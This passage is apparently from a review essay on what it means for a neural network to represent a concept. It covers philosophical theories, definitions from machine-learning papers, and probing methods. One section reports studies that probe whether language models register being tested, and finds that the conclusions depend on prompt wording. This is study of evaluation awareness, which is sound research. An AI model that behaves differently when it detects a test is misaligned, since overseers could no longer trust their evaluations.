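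Outlines pose another difficulty for Fodor's account. Dogs might raise the score only because doglike outlines do, while a cardboard outline would raise it even if real dogs didn't. By Fodor's standard, the direction would then represent an outline. His defenders can reply that a state represents dogs when dogs can trigger it through many features, such as the face, gait and coat, that have little in common except that they belong to dogs. This seems right, and researchers could test whether a direction responds to many such features. A direction that responded only to one kind of outline would be a poor candidate for representing dogs.

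### History

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function. A smoke alarm's function is to detect smoke, so it is in error when a hot shower sets it off, however regularly this happens. In the versions that Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan (1984) and Fred Dretske (1988), a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. Dretske emphasised what the state indicates, and Millikan what the parts of the system that use the state need in order to succeed. A state gets its function from its history, because systems of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour.

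Training adjusts a neural network's weights to keep what works, although the network doesn't evolve in the biological sense. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow Mollo and Millière in treating training as a form of selection that gives internal states functions. If the garden network developed its direction because high scores for dogs led to correct captions, then the direction's function is to indicate dogs, and a high score for a fox is an error.

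This answer depends on the training history. If the people who labelled the training photographs also mistook dim foxes for dogs, training rewarded high scores for both, and the direction's function may well be to indicate dogs or dim foxes. A few labellers' mistakes could therefore change what the direction represents. If the training set contained no dim foxes, a teleosemanticist can say that only dogs helped to explain why the direction survived. But every dog in that training set was also a dog in daylight, so the history supports "dog in daylight" equally well. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan makes a more general form of this complaint, saying that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as we usually assume. For example, whatever natural relation connects a mental state to cows also connects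 it to stages in the lives of cows.

Another objection comes from Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman behaves like anyone else, but his internal states have no history, so on the classical teleosemantic view they represent nothing. The equivalent would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of the trained garden network exactly. It would write the same captions, but on this view the trained network's errors about foxes would not count as errors when this network made them.

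Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion. As Landau and Keren report his view, Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Shea holds that functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution, so his account can accommodate trained networks without much difficulty. The random network is a harder case because its weights don't change with use. It might still acquire contents if its owners kept it running because its captions were good, though how long this would take is unclear.

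If any historical theory is right, two networks with identical weights can represent different things. A researcher who had only the finished network could then measure every activation and try every intervention without finding out what it represents. This is uncomfortable for interpretability but not absurd, since one of two identical coins can be genuine and the other a forgery because of where they were made.

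### Roles

On a conceptual-role account, a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states, including what it leads the system to infer. Suppose a high score makes the garden network more likely to write "barking" and "lead", even when the picture shows a fox in poor light. The network is then treating the fox as a dog, so the direction represents dogs and the caption is false. Suppose instead that a later layer combines the score with a measure of brightness, and the caption for high-scoring pictures in poor light reads "a dog or a fox". The score would then work as a preliminary sign, and a high score for a fox in poor light would not be an error. A researcher could distinguish these cases by following the computation through the later layers, without any record of how the network was trained.

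It is hard to say which inferences help to fix a concept, and Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004) presents this as a dilemma. If every inference involving dogs helps to fix the concept of a dog, then two people with slightly different beliefs about dogs have different concepts, and they cannot agree or disagree about dogs. A network that learnt one new fact about terriers would also have a new concept of a dog. If only some inferences count, there must be a principle for choosing them. The traditional principle separates inferences that hold because of meaning alone, such as "it's a dog, so it's an animal", from those that depend on facts about the world. Fodor thinks nobody has explained what puts an inference in the first group.

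Some role theorists accept similar concepts in place of identical ones. Fodor rejects this, but it may be good enough for a researcher. If the "dog" states in two networks lead to nearly all the same inferences, that is useful to know, even if no principle determines whether the states have exactly the same content.

### Sorting, inferring and thinking about dogs

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues against a broader view he calls concept pragmatism, which holds that having a concept is being able to tell its instances from other things, to accept certain inferences involving it, or both. He observes in a footnote that cognitive psychologists routinely use discrimination to test whether a creature has a concept. He accepts sorting as evidence, but denies that having a concept consists in being able to sort. For Fodor, to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such.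 If Granny's favourite animals happen to be dogs, thinking of them as dogs would show that someone has the concept, but thinking of them only as Granny's favourite animals would not.

Fodor argues that sorting depends on a concept the sorter already has. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept of a barking thing but no concept of a dog could still sort dogs from everything else. To find out which concept this person was using, we would ask how they would sort silent dogs and barking seals. Researchers do much the same when they look for reviews that use cheerful wording but reach a hostile verdict. Fodor grants that such cases help, but some concepts, such as "triangle" and "closed figure with three sides", apply to the same things in every possible case, so no example could separate them. The only sorting that guarantees possession of the concept "triangle"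 is sorting things *as* triangles, and it would be circular to define having the concept that way, because only someone who already has it can sort things as triangles.

In another argument, Fodor concludes that having a concept can't consist in an ability to recognise its instances, because concepts combine in a way that such abilities do not. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some died long ago and some may look so much like cats that we could never tell. If having the concept required perfect sorting, he says, "only God has the concept DOG". A pragmatist must therefore ask only for the ability to sort good examples in favourable conditions, so mistakes about foxes at dusk don't count. But the best conditions for recognising one property may differ from the best conditions for recognising another. Fodor imagines a bluebird that flies at night. Blue things are best recognised in daylight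 and night-flying things at night, so a person could be good at recognising both and very bad at recognising the bird. Yet anyone who can think about blue things and about night-flying things can think about blue things that fly at night.

Being able to think about dogs also sounds like an ability, so Fodor's view may be closer to pragmatism than he suggests, although a test couldn't simply measure this ability. Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, object that he makes thinking prior to doing, and so allows for a thinker who never acts. They argue that in creatures that evolved, thought exists to guide action, and what their thoughts are about depends at least partly on what they do. It's unclear how much of this applies to a network that only writes captions.

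Georges Rey, in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004), argues that Fodor's own theory of content faces the same objections as sorting theories. Every triangle has three sides, so a theory that explains a state's content by what causes the state will have trouble distinguishing the concept of being a triangle from the concept of having three sides. Rey also rejects the charge that definitions of logical words such as "and" are circular. Fodor had argued that inferring "John swims" from "John and Mary swim" shows a grasp of "and" only in someone who already understands the word. Rey replies that functional or computational definitions, which Fodor himself helped to develop, avoid the circularity. For example, an electronic circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" without first understanding anything.

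Rey's reply suits neural networks, since researchers can describe what a network computes without crediting it with reasons. It works better for "and", which can be defined by a short list of operations, than for "dog", for which nobody has such a list. Fodor's arguments therefore don't refute an ability view of concepts, but they make it harder to complete. Fodor writes, "Epistemology is one thing, semantics is quite another," and his arguments do give good grounds for keeping a test of sorting separate from an account of what the test is meant to detect.

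### Definitions in machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers usually want a definition of "concept" that they can compute with. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a concept as a function *c* that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the concept is present. A neuron, or a direction, is also a function *f* of the input. To find out what it represents, they take a set *C* of candidate concepts and choose the one whose values are most similar to those of *f*:

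*ĉ* = arg max<sub>*c* ∈ *C*</sub> sim(*f*, *c*).

One measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of inputs on which *f* and *c* agree. Yan and colleagues justify the general approach by citing a criterion many researchers use, that a neuron represents whatever concept its activation classifies well. This criterion defines representation operationally, with classification as the test.

In the garden, "dog" agrees with the direction on 970 of the 1,000 photographs, or 97%. "Dog or fox in poor light" agrees on all of them. The method therefore chooses the disjunction, unless nobody included it among the candidates. A larger sample only makes this choice more certain. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every candidate's measured accuracy on *n* random inputs is within

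*r* = √( ln(2|*C*|/*δ*) / 2*n* )

of its true accuracy, where |*C*| is the number of candidates. The winner's true accuracy is then at most 2*r* below that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, *r* is 2.3 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a gap of 4.6 points and either description could win. With 24,000 photographs the gap falls just below 3 points, and the guarantee rules "dog" out. The extra data would make us confident in a description under which the network never errs.

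The theorem is useful for telling researchers how far they can trust a similarity score from a limited sample. But Yan and colleagues also want to catch explanations that are wrong in a stronger sense. They give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents lung opacity but really responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If every opaque lung in the data carried the markings and no clear lung did, the two concepts would be equally similar to the neuron, and under the similarity definition lung opacity would be as correct an explanation as the markings.

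Other methods define a concept by a set of examples. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, a user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. Räz objects in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that a set of examples doesn't determine a meaning. Freiesleben imagines in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) a set in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the classifier's direction could stand for "orange" as easily as for "basketball". A user who collected pictures of dogs and of foxes in daylight for the garden network couldn't tell whether the direction stood for "dog" or for "dog or fox in poor light".

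Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which is less tied to one test. Requiring reuse is helpful because a direction that the network uses both for captions and for deciding when to send an alert, for example, is more likely to represent something of general importance. But the definition doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because the network could reuse "dog or dim fox" as often as "dog".

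A more ambitious definition concerns where the data came from. For Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a concept is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved factor in the process that generated the text, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. Each variable *z*<sub>i</sub> takes one of a limited number of values. They show that, under certain conditions, a language model's activation for a text *x* is approximately

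*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*); …; log *p*(*z*<sub>ℓ</sub> | *x*)] + *b*.

The brackets contain the log probability of each possible value of each concept, given the text. The matrix *A* mixes these numbers, and *b* is a constant. So the model's activations would encode, for example, the probability that the text is about dogs, and one could in principle recover it by undoing the mixing.

If something similar holds for images, a high dog score for a dim picture of a fox need not be a mistake, because the score would reflect the probability of a dog given a murky picture, and that probability may be high. However, one of Liu and colleagues' conditions is that the input leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Most photographs may meet this condition, but dim pictures of foxes are the kind that don't.

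The definition also avoids the disjunction problem only if "dog" is one of the factors that generated the data and "dog or dim fox" is not. That is plausible for photographs, since the animal helped to cause the picture, but the factors that generated the text on the internet are harder to know. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, avoid this difficulty by using an artificial language whose rules they know. They studied a transformer trained on short programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program but not the states in between, which are therefore latent variables. Their probes gave evidence that the model had learnt to represent these intermediate states, even for new sequences of actions.

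Even in this small world, the data can fail to determine the value of a latent variable. Jin and Rinard describe alternative rules in which the instruction to put down a marker makes the robot jump to a random location, and the next instruction brings it back and puts the marker down. Given a single training example, these rules explain the text as well as the real ones do. The hidden state between the two instructions is then "free", because rival explanations of the same data give it different values. For some concepts, we can't even describe a rival. As an example, Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb.

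Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, commit to much less. They call any subspace of a model's representation space a "feature" and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, they would conclude only that refusal is decodable there, not that the model represents refusal there. They argue that what someone can discover depends on the interactions available. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so telling them apart takes a magnet. By the same reasoning, researchers who have no pictures taken at dusk can't distinguish the two descriptions of the garden direction, and should claim only that one or the other is correct.

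### From encoding to understanding

In ordinary machine-learning usage, a representation is just an internal encoding that a model can use. Landau and Keren think this usage serves engineers well, but they object that the meaning changes when researchers draw larger conclusions. Their main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which is meant to explain why larger and better models organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways. If one model gives two pictures similar activations, another tends to do so too. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are all approximating a single underlying reality.

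Landau and Keren argue that this evidence wouldn't show what the models represent even if none of the similarity were due to chance. Two garden networks that both gave high scores to dogs and dim foxes would match perfectly, but they might both represent dogs and make the same mistakes, or both represent the category "dog or dim fox" and make none. To decide between these possibilities, Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the internal states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and establish what they cause inside the model. They think researchers who do this work can legitimately move from the engineering sense to the philosophical one.

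Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model has a kind of conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of one thing through a single internal feature. Their main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. It responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that a sceptic could call this mere correlation, since any efficient predictor will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced its data. They therefore also ask whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Finally, they argue that the feature can be applied correctly or incorrectly because training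 has given it a function.

This combines informational, conceptual-role and teleosemantic evidence, which together make a better case than any one of them alone. However, the requirements conflict. A direction that scores as high for foxes in dim light as for dogs would fail the specificity test and so wouldn't count as a dog feature. But if it had to respond only to dogs to represent dogs, it could never misrepresent a fox as a dog. The natural compromise is to require specificity only in normal conditions, which a historical theory could be used to identify. The experiment with the amplified feature is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a state can have dramatic effects at ten times its normal maximum but little effect at ordinary levels. In any case, Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogue of human conceptual understanding.

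Räz is more doubtful, although his requirements are weaker. He associates concepts with abilities and doesn't require consciousness or mental states. Having a concept involves sorting its instances and, to capture its meaning, representing some inferences, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. He thinks networks do learn such connections. One network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars apparently developed a detector for aeroplanes. But researchers identify such detectors by looking at examples, and where they see a plane the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Automatic methods have the same problem because they can only pick the best concept from a fixed list, which may not include the right one.

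He recommends trusting a concept more when several quite different methods agree on it. But the methods could share a mistake, as with the sentiment tests that all followed negative words. For example, someone who supplied pictures of planes for one method and then inspected the images produced by another could mistake the shiny tube for a plane both times.

Freiesleben considers the narrower idea that single units in a network represent human concepts. He requires that a unit respond to instances of the concept, and that removing or altering the unit remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. In well-known work on image classifiers, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the part of an image that activated a unit with the part that people had labelled, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. Freiesleben points out that even the best examples they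 illustrated reached only 30%, and that they counted a unit as a detector from 4% upwards. As many as 37 units in one network qualified as aeroplane detectors. In a later study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

These figures are strong evidence against the view that single units represent concepts, but weaker evidence against the view that directions do, because a direction can draw on many units at once. If 37 units together detect aeroplanes, removing one may do little harm because the others remain. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also make little difference, but this is a guess. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use.

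His two requirements are a good guide to evidence, but they don't determine what the garden direction represents. It responds to both dogs and dim foxes, and removing it would presumably stop the network from labelling either "dog". To call its response to the foxes a mistake, we also have to appeal to the network's history or to what its later layers do with the score.

The table gives the answer for the garden direction on each account, and the evidence a researcher would need.

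| Account | What the direction represents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Simple informational | Dogs or foxes in poor light | Scores for a wide range of inputs and conditions |
| Asymmetric dependence | Dogs, if the response to foxes depends on the response to dogs and not the reverse | Retraining or editing that removes one response, with a reason for removing it in that way |
| Teleosemantic, including Shea's version | Dogs, if responding to dogs is what made the direction useful | The training data and labels, and a history of how the network came to use the direction |
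| Conceptual role | Dogs, if later layers treat every high score as a sign of a dog | A trace of the later computation, and a principle for deciding which effects matter |
| Concepts as abilities | No answer for the direction alone, since the whole network has or lacks the concept | Varied tests of sorting and inference, and a standard for how much is enough |
| Fodor's view of having a concept | No answer for the direction alone, since having the concept means being able to think about dogs as such | Evidence of such thoughts, for which sorting and inferring are fallible signs |
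| Labelling function | Whichever candidate best matches the scores | Labelled inputs and a list of candidates |
| Set of examples | Whatever separates the examples from the counterexamples | Examples that vary everything except the intended concept |
| Reusable unit of information | Dogs or the disjunction, whichever the network reuses | Evidence that the same direction serves several tasks |
| Latent variable | Roughly, how probable it is that a dog is present | A well-supported model of how the data arose |

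## What a successful probe establishes

Almost every account of representation requires evidence about which inputs go with which activations, and researchers usually gather it with a probe. To probe a language model for sentiment, a researcher might label 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative, run each one through the model and record the activation it produces at one layer. She then trains a classifier on 1,500 of the activations, adjusting its weights until it assigns high probabilities to the right labels, and tests it on the other 500. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

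The held-out reviews matter because a classifier with enough weights can fit its training examples by memorizing them. If it also does well on new reviews, the activations must differ between positive and negative reviews in some regular way.

### Why a low loss guarantees information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an operational version of "bears information". A network's activations bear information about a property if and only if someone can find a successful probe for it. A probe takes an activation *h* and outputs a probability for each label. Harding counts it as successful if its average cross-entropy loss on held-out inputs falls below some threshold. The loss on one review is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In base 2, that is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.07 bits for 0.95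 and 4.32 bits for 0.05.

The justification comes from information theory. Let *Z* be the label. Its entropy, *H*(*Z*), measures how uncertain the label is for someone who hasn't seen the activation, and it equals 1 bit if half the reviews are negative. The conditional entropy, *H*(*Z*|*h*), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen it. The mutual information between label and activation is the difference:

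*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*).

Nobody can calculate *H*(*Z*|*h*) directly, because it depends on the true probability *p*(*Z*|*h*) of each label given the activation, and the probe supplies only an estimate of this, *q*(*Z*|*h*). But the probe's expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log *q*(*Z*|*h*)] = E[−log *p*(*Z*|*h*)] + E[log (*p*(*Z*|*h*) / *q*(*Z*|*h*))].

The first part is *H*(*Z*|*h*). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, because no set of probabilities has a lower expected loss than the true set. The loss is therefore at least *H*(*Z*|*h*), and so

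*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss.

Suppose that a probe always gives one label a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. If the probe were equally accurate but 99.9999% confident, its rare mistakes would raise the loss to almost 1 bit and lower the bound to almost zero. Recalibrating its probabilities would restore the bound.

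The guarantee holds for the expected loss over the population the reviews came from. A test on 500 reviews only estimates that loss, and a good result on film reviews does not guarantee a good result on letters to landlords.

This guarantee is also fairly weak. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), from which Harding takes the bound, points out that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them, and processing can't add information that the sentence lacked. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights would presumably carry just as much information about sentiment as a trained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that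 researchers need a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already tried to separate the network's contribution to a probe's accuracy from the probe's own. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because these tags follow no rule of grammar, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

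| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict grammatical labels equally well, but the largest predicts nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making the word easier to identify.

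Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict a label from activations only if the information is there, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They are right about information, but by the same standard ELMo's activations also bear information about the random tags, since the activation identifies the word and the word determines the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags. By the selectivity measure, that probe would have been the least selective in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in the activations.

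ELMo's activations carry information about tags that Hewitt and Liang drew at random after ELMo was trained, but nobody would say that ELMo represents those tags. Carrying information therefore can't be sufficient for representing, and Harding also requires that the system use the information and be capable of misrepresenting. Selectivity adds a rough measure of how easily a probe can extract the information. The linear probe extracted real grammar much more easily than arbitrary tags, and this difference is some evidence about how ELMo organises words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures ease by how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting the probe's complexity towards the length. One advantage is that the result depends less on tuning the probe.

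High selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues take it to be. They read it as a sign that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property itself, but random labels break the activations' connection with every nuisance variable as well as with the target. A probe that detected negative words instead of unfavourable verdicts would still score much higher on the real labels than on random ones.

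Researchers can design a control for a confound they have thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. This is good evidence against position as the explanation, but some other difference between the successful and unsuccessful states could still explain the result.

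### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Even a perfectly accurate probe can mix its target with a nuisance variable. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two scores. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let *N* be 1 or 0 in the same way for the food. The first score is *T*, and the second is *T* + *αN*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.5, the second score is 1 or 1.5 when the review praises the service and 0 or 0.5 when it complains, so a threshold of 0.75 classifies every review correctly even though the score also depends on the food.

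| | Bad food | Good food |
|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good service | 1 | 1.5 |

On both scores, every review that praises the service gets at least 1, and every review that complains about it gets at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score ranks positives above negatives, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative. But rewriting only the sentence about the food would leave the first score unchanged and move the second by half a point.

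The difference doesn't matter for reaching a verdict on each review, but it does if someone reads the score as an amount. Two restaurants with equally good waiters would get different average service scores if one had a better cook. The mutual-information bound wouldn't distinguish the two scores, because both determine *T* completely. Reviews in which service and food conflict helped to expose the tests that followed negative words, but they wouldn't help here, because good service with bad food still scores above bad service with good food.

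Klein measured how often real probes behave like the second score, using two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four settings had a target, a nuisance, and a set of edits meant to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. For example, it swapped pronouns and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses, and removed a negation from a product review by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".

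Two language models, one of which had written most of the edits, then judged them. Each judge saw the original and the edited text in random order, without being told which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found no change in the target, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Both judges also had to find that the nuisance had changed, except in product reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms.

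For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 standard probes, using three methods at seven depths, on data in which target and nuisance matched 90% of the time. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score when an edit flips the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the food moves the service score as far as changing the service would. The last two columns give the range among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

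| Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

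For some of the best Qwen probes, rewriting the food sentence moved the service score most of the way to the other class. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes would do this, since the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't identify them either, because every nearly optimal service probe responded strongly to service edits, while sensitivity to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

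The two sets of product reviews show that the sensitivity comes from how Klein selected the training reviews. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas people write "I" and "my" about equally often in both. Klein selected the training reviews so that each nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. Typical sensitivity was then 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person, which was linked to the target only through this selection, but just 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

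The problem mostly disappeared when target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data. The average shift for the best probes then stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and the first person. The problem was harder to remove in the restaurant reviews. In Qwen, sensitivity to food still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and individual edits often moved the score considerably up or down even where the average was small. One reason is that the directions for good service and good food point partly the same way in activation space, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced data alone can't be relied on to separate them.

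Researchers who can't balance their data can still choose better probes. Klein tried selecting them by how well they ranked the cases where target and nuisance conflict. This can't distinguish between the two perfect scores, but real scores are noisy, so a large contribution from the nuisance causes ranking errors. When the candidates included probes with the nuisance direction removed, this method lowered sensitivity in every setting, by 0.04 to 0.34, and reduced average AUROC by at most 0.007.

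Klein states several limits. Each setting tests one nuisance, so a probe that ignores food might still respond to the price. The probes were all linear, on two models of moderate size. The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept, and the accepted ones may not be typical. Two further language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and flagged 12% to 22% of them for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for producing broken text. The study examines what a score tracks in the text and does not establish what the model does with that information.

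The negation edits also show that an operational test of this kind assumes an answer to what sentiment includes. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but arguably makes the complaint harsher. If sentiment includes the strength of an opinion, the edit has changed the sentiment, and a probe whose score moves is behaving correctly, but if sentiment is only the direction of the opinion, the same movement counts against the probe. Klein sensibly told the judges to check for strength, but the edits can't show whether strength is part of sentiment.

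### One concept, 36 pairs of prompts

Some probes use no labelled training set in the usual sense. The researcher writes prompts that involve the concept and prompts that don't, and takes the difference between their average activations as the probe's direction. Several groups have used this method to look for signs that a language model registers being tested, and two of them reached opposite conclusions about whether the signal is stronger or weaker in larger models.

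In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) suspected that a probe's direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to produce it. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task that followed was byte-for-byte identical. Each pair produced a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël then scored every direction by how far its AUROC at the best layer departed from 0.5 on the same 400 texts, which other researchers had labelled as testing or deployment.

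One of the six test introductions describes supervisors watching the session live. The correlation between score and the log of model size was +0.94 when this introduction was paired with one about an agent halfway through a job for a user, and −0.82 when it was paired with one about a private chat that nobody records. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative, and both published results lie inside that range. A researcher could therefore have unintentionally reached either conclusion through the choice of prompts.

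When Noël divided the 400 texts in half and recalculated everything, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78. This suggests that the correlations over four models are not just noise, since the same noise would have to appear in both halves. The direction for each pair of prompts was also stable across tasks. Two directions built from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37.

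In the main design, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed with the prompt, so using more prompts would improve the comparison, but testing on more texts would barely help. Noël estimates that a reasonably reliable comparison needs about nine pairs, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those estimates rest on four models from one family and on prompts that Noël designed to vary. In two other families, most correlations were positive, but some were again negative. Wording may not always matter this much, since Du and colleagues found nearly the same average direction for sentiment whatever the tone or audience.

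The 400 labelled texts are also a problem, because the "testing" texts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, the "deployment" texts are real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by keeping one published set of prompt pairs and randomly swapping the labels within each pair, so that the resulting direction had no consistent meaning. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A score well above chance is therefore weak evidence here that a direction has anything to do with tests. Noël adds that models may still represent being tested.

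### Prompts drawn from a stated population

If the score depends on the prompts, researchers can respond by stating exactly where the prompts came from. Wilam (2026) does this for Python in *Calibrated concept profiles*, using a small code model, OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam measures how each of the model's 147,456 neurons responds to a construct such as the *for* loop, without training a probe.

The method uses three sets of generated prompts. In the first set, "for" begins a loop, and in the second it has some other role, such as a word in a comment or string. Subtracting the average activation on the second set from the average on the first removes the effect of the word itself, much as a control task is meant to. The third set is ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron normally varies at that kind of position. Each neuron's final score is measured in units of that variation. A program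 chooses everything around the target, including variable names and nearby statements, at rates taken mostly from 253,398 public Python files, and logs each choice.

Wilam generated every set twice to measure how much the results depend on chance. For 188 constructs, the two profiles (lists of 147,456 figures) had a median cosine of 0.986. Nine checks then determine whether a profile is usable and for what. Two strict checks test whether shuffled labels, or two halves of the same set, would produce a profile of similar size. For all 31 constructs tested, the real profiles were at least six times larger than this baseline. The other seven checks limit how profiles can be interpreted, for example by ruling out comparisons between prompts of different lengths for constructs that are sensitive to length.

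A linear probe was much less informative about the same model. Its median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint and 99.9% at the end of training, so accuracy, unlike the profiles, could hardly distinguish one construct or stage of training from another. In the profiles, the neurons most responsive to "for" in a loop overlapped by only about 25% with those most responsive to "for" in a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list, compared with 87% for two draws of the same construct and 5% expected by chance.

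But the profiles also changed with the mixture of prompts. When Wilam re-weighted the logged choices to different proportions, the typical profile moved 2.3 times as far as it did when the program drew new prompts. Only four of the 188 profiles moved less than the distance between two draws. The generator also didn't match the surrounding statements as closely as planned. For *with* statements, correcting the mismatch moved the profile by 5.5 times the difference between draws. Wilam reports both problems as limitations of the method, along with its testing so far on only one model and one language.

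### Stimuli as a hidden definition

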